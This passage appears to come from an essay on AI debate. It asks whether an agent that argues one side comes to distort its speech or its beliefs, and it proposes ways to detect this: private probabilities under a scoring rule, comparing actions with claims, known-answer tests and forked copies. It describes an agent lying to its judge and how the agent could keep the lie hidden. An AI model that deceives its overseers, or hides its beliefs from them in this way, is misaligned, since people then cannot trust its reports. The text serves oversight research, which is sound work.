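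People also have social reasons to bring their beliefs into line with their words, such as a dislike of feeling like hypocrites or a wish to look consistent in front of a researcher. An artificial agent wouldn't have those motives unless its designers or training supplied them. Schwardmann and colleagues doubt that self-presentation explains their results. Debaters admitted to a more balanced set of arguments after the debate than before, and excluding the 19% who had roughly guessed the study's purpose didn't weaken the effect.

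The audience affects how people think, too. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on this effect. People who expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to shift towards those views. If they don't know the audience's views, they tend to consider more sides of the question and anticipate objections. They do this most when they learn about the audience before forming an opinion, and when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. People who have already committed to a position are more likely to look for ways to defend it.

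A familiar judge encourages a persistent agent to conform, though this could change what the agent says without changing what it believes. Judges whose opinions it can't predict might make it examine both sides, because it would have to prepare for more objections. Both effects could come from reward alone. People probably defend their earlier commitments partly out of embarrassment, but debate can create a similar pressure without it. In the original debate game, a proposer that changes its answer from Alaska to Hawaii loses, so a proposer that discovers it was wrong has a reason to look for a defence of its first answer.

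### Which distortion a designer could detect

On the questions that debate is meant for, distorted speech should be easier to detect than changed beliefs. An agent that only distorts its speech still has the accurate belief and uses it to plan, so something inside the agent contradicts its words. When its beliefs have changed as well, its words, plans and private answers all agree, and a designer needs outside evidence to see that they are wrong. This is an inference from how the agent works, and nobody has tested it on a brain-like agent.

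The debating experiment suggests one test. Designers could ask the agent for a private probability that the judge never sees, and score it whenever a random investigation settles the question. The debaters' scoring rule gives

score = 1 − (outcome − probability)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that thinks salt is 40% likely expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 40%, but only 0.51 if it repeats the 90% it told the judge. Reporting 40% therefore pays, and exposes the gap between its belief and its public claim. An agent that really believes 90% will report 90%, and only a poor record over many investigations will reveal the problem.

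The agent might still repeat its public claim if it suspected that the judge would find out, or if it had more to gain from keeping up the lie. Designers could then look at what it does. If it blames salt in public but keeps sending inspectors to weigh lorries, it shows that it doesn't believe its own claim. To hide this, it would have to plan its repairs around the false story and accept worse results.

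Questions with known answers can make distorted beliefs easier to detect than deliberate lying. An agent with distorted beliefs has no reason to hide them, so it gets those questions wrong, while an agent that knows the truth can answer honestly whenever it recognizes a test. A lie detector that reads the agent's internal activity has the opposite weakness, because it can't find a lie in an agent that believes what it is saying.

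Unlike psychologists, designers can copy their subject. They could make two copies of the agent from one snapshot, have one argue for salt and the other for lorries for a month, and then compare their private probabilities. If both copies answered honestly, a systematic gap would show that arguing had changed their beliefs, even if nobody could settle the questions. If the gap and the spread of answers matched those of the human debaters, asking each copy about 225 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Asking both copies the same questions should reduce that number.

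The copies should also get the same evidence, or at least the same access to it, so that any difference between them comes from the side each one argued. But the test measures only changes that happen after the copying. If ten years of debates have already led the agent to overestimate the harms of salt, both copies will start with that belief, and comparing them won't reveal it.
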